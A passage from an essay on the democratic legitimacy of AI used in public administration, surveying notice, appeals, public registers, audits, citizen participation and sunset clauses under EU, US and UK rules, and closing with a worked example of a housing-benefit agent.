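A government could follow this advice cynically. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang which found that people in China saw policies as more legitimate when they took the form of law, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. This was true even of online censorship, though signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. A benefits office might similarly win undeserved acceptance by publishing a rulebook and opening an appeals desk that never reverses a decision, a practice Abiri calls "legitimacy-washing".

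Abiri replies that the principles count only when they have real effects. Reviewers must have a guaranteed right to see the record, the body under review must not choose which cases they hear, and people who challenge decisions must sometimes win. He also expects people to lose faith in procedures they can see are just for show. This is too hopeful, because people can't always tell when a procedure is for show, and experiments suggest that almost any explanation raises trust. The conditions are a better answer, since anyone can check them without asking how people feel. But they apply to the institution rather than to public opinion, so Abiri ends up closer to the moral sense of legitimacy than he began. He also concedes that disclosing faults without a way to fix them can lower trust. A good safeguard may therefore make a government less popular, at least for a while.

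### The rules in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that help public authorities decide who gets essential benefits. A public body that uses one must assess its effect on fundamental rights beforehand, register the use in an EU database, and assign trained people to oversee the system, with authority to step in. People who think a decision made using such a system has harmed them can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

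Most of this has no practical force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the duties on oversight and rights assessment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. It did not move the dates for registration and explanation, but those duties concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems also do not apply until December 2027. For systems that public authorities already use by December 2027, the deadline is August 2030, unless the design changes significantly before then.

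In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies by memorandum. Abiri cites its 2024 memo, M-24-10, as a sign that regulators had begun to write the conditions of legitimacy into their rules. The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo is stricter about "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies that use it must follow seven practices:

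- test the system before using it;
- assess its impact;
- monitor it in use;
- train the staff who operate it;
- provide human oversight;
- offer human review and appeals;
- take feedback from users and the public.

An agency that does not comply must stop using the system. However, the memo states that it creates no rights for the public, so someone an agency has wronged cannot rely on the memo in court.

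Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is narrower, requiring central departments to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions or deals with the public. It only encourages the wider public sector to do so, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*.

### Notice and reasons

The state can give people notice that software is involved and reasons that explain why it matters to their case. Together, these safeguards serve publicity and make an appeal possible.

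Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* explains that the EU's duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot has applied since August 2026. A fraud score that works in the background can do a claimant more harm, but the AI Act's right to an explanation of such a score depends on rules that have been delayed. Until those rules apply, claimants have to rely mainly on data protection law, including its limits on automated decisions. In the United States, M-24-10 required federal agencies to give notice, but none of the seven practices in its replacement requires it.

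Explanations raise trust more reliably than notices do, but the better reason to give them is that they help people challenge decisions. If a letter says that the office stopped a claimant's benefit because her wages rose in March, she can send her March payslip to show that they didn't. The office must also rerun the case to check that the wages changed the outcome.

### An appeal that changes something

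An appeal addresses the problem of domination if the reviewer can reverse the decision. M-25-21 requires "timely human review" and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and lets agencies use their existing procedures. Relying on those procedures is sensible where they work, but "when appropriate" gives agencies a lot of discretion. In April 2026, neither of the State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had any information about an appeal process, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

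Reviewers also need evidence of what the software did. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that an American agency's use of an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Material that the agency relies on for a decision is more likely to count as one. Even then, some of it may be "intermediary", which lets the agency destroy it once the next record exists. This may be harmless for a draft press release, but for a benefit claim it could remove the only evidence that the software misread a document.

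A rule can require human review, but an agency may also lack the people to do it. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

Robodebt shows a different weakness, since nothing changed for anyone else when claimants won at the tribunal. Abiri proposes a public register of appeals that lists the results and any rule changes that followed, which would make such inaction much harder to hide. A stronger rule would require an office to reopen similar cases whenever an appeal exposes a fault that they may share.

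### Public registers

A public register reduces secrecy across the whole government by letting voters, journalists and legislators find out which AI systems it uses. Few claimants could discover this alone.

Britain was slow to publish records of the algorithms its public bodies use. In late 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, admitted that the public sector "hasn’t taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" about algorithms, according to Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government*. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported that, as of May 2025, the government had recently published 26 records from central government and 10 from devolved and local bodies. The OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that the total later reached 125 and that departments met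 a target to publish records for every eligible tool they had identified by March 2025.

That is real progress, but the target left out the public bodies attached to departments and covered only tools that the departments had identified themselves. The number of records is also a poor measure of how useful they are. One record describes the supercomputer that produces Britain's weather forecasts, which is unlikely to affect decisions about anyone's benefits. Officials may withhold information that could prejudice law enforcement or help people game a system, so the register may contain the least information about fraud detection and policing.

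The American inventory is much larger. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, of which 445, or 12.3%, were high-impact. More than 85% of the entries for high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was controlling the risks. An agency may test a system and fail to report it, so the missing information doesn't prove that the protections were missing. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the protections in place, and some added the missing information around then. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, completed the entries for all 90 of its high-impact uses in operation.

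A bigger problem is that agencies classify their own systems. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies decided 110 uses were not high-impact, although OMB presumes that uses of that kind are. Brookings also found 32 uses that agencies had treated as risky in 2024 but not in 2025, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not a "principal basis" for a decision.

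Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all. Her test would cover more of the trivial uses but be harder to evade. Under the current test, an agency can avoid the safeguards by saying that an official decides, even if the official almost always follows the software. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reported that the government's personnel office said in August 2026 that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category.

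The AI Act has a similar exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work. A supplier that relies on the exception still has to register the system and document its reasons, and national authorities can ask to see them. But the 2026 amendment removed the summary of those reasons from the public entry.

Departments with coercive powers have been among the least forthcoming. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency have not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards. One of the department's high-impact tools, Mobile Fortify, lets agents identify people by photographing their faces. The main evidence that registers work is that outsiders could find these gaps. It is less clear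 whether registers raise trust. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that the British government evaluated this in March 2026, but does not give the result.

### Impact assessments and independent audits

An impact assessment makes a public body think about harm before it acts. Under M-25-21, an agency has to record what the system is for, whether its data is suitable and whom it might harm. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The signature shows who made the decision. A workshop could not have decided to drop HMRC's payroll check if that decision had needed a senior official's signature.

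The weakness is that agencies assess themselves. By the April 2026 deadline, NASA had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use. The Department of Energy no longer classified two of its uses as high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. FedScoop found that five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not posted updated inventories. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, though the agency must publish a summary of its reasons. Agencies have rarely used waivers so far, perhaps because reclassifying a system is easier.

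An independent audit checks an agency's claims about itself. Audits have a fairly good record of finding faults. The National Audit Office exposed HMRC's errors, and an inspectorate found fault with Sweden's parental benefit model. But the Swedish agency kept using the model for years afterwards, so an auditor also needs the power to make an agency respond, or a legislature that will make it respond.

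American inspectors general have begun to examine how agencies manage AI. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general called for a governance board and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). FedScoop also reported that an earlier audit had found that the agency began to comply with the AI inventory law only that spring, although it had used machine learning to look for loan fraud since at least 2021.

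Auditors need access and skill as well. Contractors helped build 72% of the American systems in operation whose origins Brookings could establish, so contracts have to give auditors access. Engin and colleagues warn that a regulator can demand transparency without being able to tell whether it has received it. The US federal government is not hiring quickly enough to solve this. It advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and the publication of Brookings' report in April 2026. In the EU, equality bodies and similar authorities will be able to obtain a system's documents through the national regulator, which may help them more than a general right to ask the supplier.

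### Taking part before adoption

Public participation addresses authorisation, because it gives people some influence over a system before it is used on them. M-25-21 asks agencies to offer the public a way to submit feedback "where appropriate", but this is closer to taking suggestions than to giving people a share in the decision.

Abiri would go further for important systems by having a representative group of citizens hear balanced evidence and discuss the rules. The responsible institution would then have to adopt their proposals or explain publicly why not. He cites James Fishkin's work on deliberation, which suggests that people reach more considered judgements when they have time and good material, and may become more willing to accept hard trade-offs. There is little direct evidence that such deliberation works for public AI systems.

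The timing of public consultation matters as much as the method. The Home Office consulted on a facial recognition law only after the police had used the cameras for years, when abandoning them would have been expensive. The subject matters too, because members of the public have little to contribute on how to train a model but are well placed to say how many eligible families losing their money is acceptable for each fraud the state stops. The people with most at stake are often short of time, so a government that wants their views should pay them to attend.

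A citizens' group has no mandate from the wider public, however carefully a government selects its members. It can inform a legislature's decision and make it harder for the legislature to decide in secret, but it cannot replace that decision.

### Ending permission

Withdrawal clauses require an office to stop using a system that fails a condition. Sunset clauses end permission on a fixed date unless someone renews it, so those who want to keep the system have to justify it. Both address the danger that an office keeps using a system after the reasons for it no longer apply.

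The withdrawal rule in M-25-21 appears to have some effect. Around the April 2026 deadline, Veterans Affairs took four high-impact uses out of operation, and the Labor Department said it had paused or ended any high-impact uses that fell short. But the rule does not cover pilots of limited scale and duration. If a pilot has no fixed end date, an agency can keep treating the system as an experiment long after people have come to depend on it.

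Real examples of sunset clauses for public AI systems are hard to find. One applies to OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo on buying language models. The memo will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. Its expiry would end the purchasing rules but leave in place any software that agencies had already bought.

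A sunset clause would have been useful in Australia, where a computer went on cancelling job seekers' payments for more than two years after the law changed. To renew the program, someone would have had to ask whether it still matched the law. But renewal becomes a formality once an office has let its experienced staff go, because ending the system would then mean ending the service.

### A benefits office introduces an agent

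Suppose a benefits office in an EU country wants an agent to handle housing benefit. The agent would read claims, ask for missing documents, calculate payments and propose stopping them when records suggest that someone no longer qualifies. If the office starts using it in November 2027 and leaves the design largely unchanged, the AI Act's high-risk duties may not bind the office until August 2030, but an office that wanted to act legitimately would not wait until then to meet them.

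| Safeguard | What the office would have to do | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and reasons | Say that an agent is involved, and give the rule and the facts behind each stopped payment | Proof that the stated reason made the difference |
| Appeal | Let an official with the full file restore the money, and keep paying until she decides | Help for people who never appeal |
| Register | Publish the agent's purpose, supplier and error rates for each group of claimants | Somebody with the time and skill to examine the entry |
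| Impact assessment | Record who could wrongly lose money, and have a senior official sign | A judgement from outside the office |
| Independent audit | Give auditors the agent's logs and a random sample of cases | The power to make the office act |
| Participation | Ask a paid, representative group which errors are worse, and answer its proposals | A democratic mandate |
| Sunset clause | Stop after two years unless the legislature renews permission | Staff who could take the work back |

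Combining the safeguards closes some of these gaps. Suppose the agent proposes to stop 4,000 payments a year, 400 of them wrongly. If one wronged family in eight appeals and wins, appeals correct 50 mistakes and leave 350. Auditors who checked a random sample of 400 cases would find about 40 mistakes, enough to estimate the error rate at 10%, give or take three points. They might also notice that most of the mistakes involved people who are paid weekly. The office could then search all 4,000 cases for that fault and repay families who had never appealed.

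Human review also takes less staff time than it first appears. If each review takes half an hour, checking all 100,000 claims would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 people working for a year. Checking only the 4,000 proposed stops would take 2,000 hours, a little more than one person's working year. So although a shortage of staff is a fair reason not to review every claim, it is a weak reason to stop a family's rent money without properly reviewing the case. Claims that the agent wrongly refuses at the start would need the same protection.

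Suppose the law contains an all-or-nothing rule like the Dutch one, so that a family with €500 of missing receipts must repay €10,000. The office could give honest notice, state the true reason and hear an appeal promptly. The register could describe the rule accurately, and auditors could confirm that the agent had applied it correctly, but the family would still owe €10,000. An impact assessment might warn of the harm, and a citizens' group might object, but only the legislature could change the rule.
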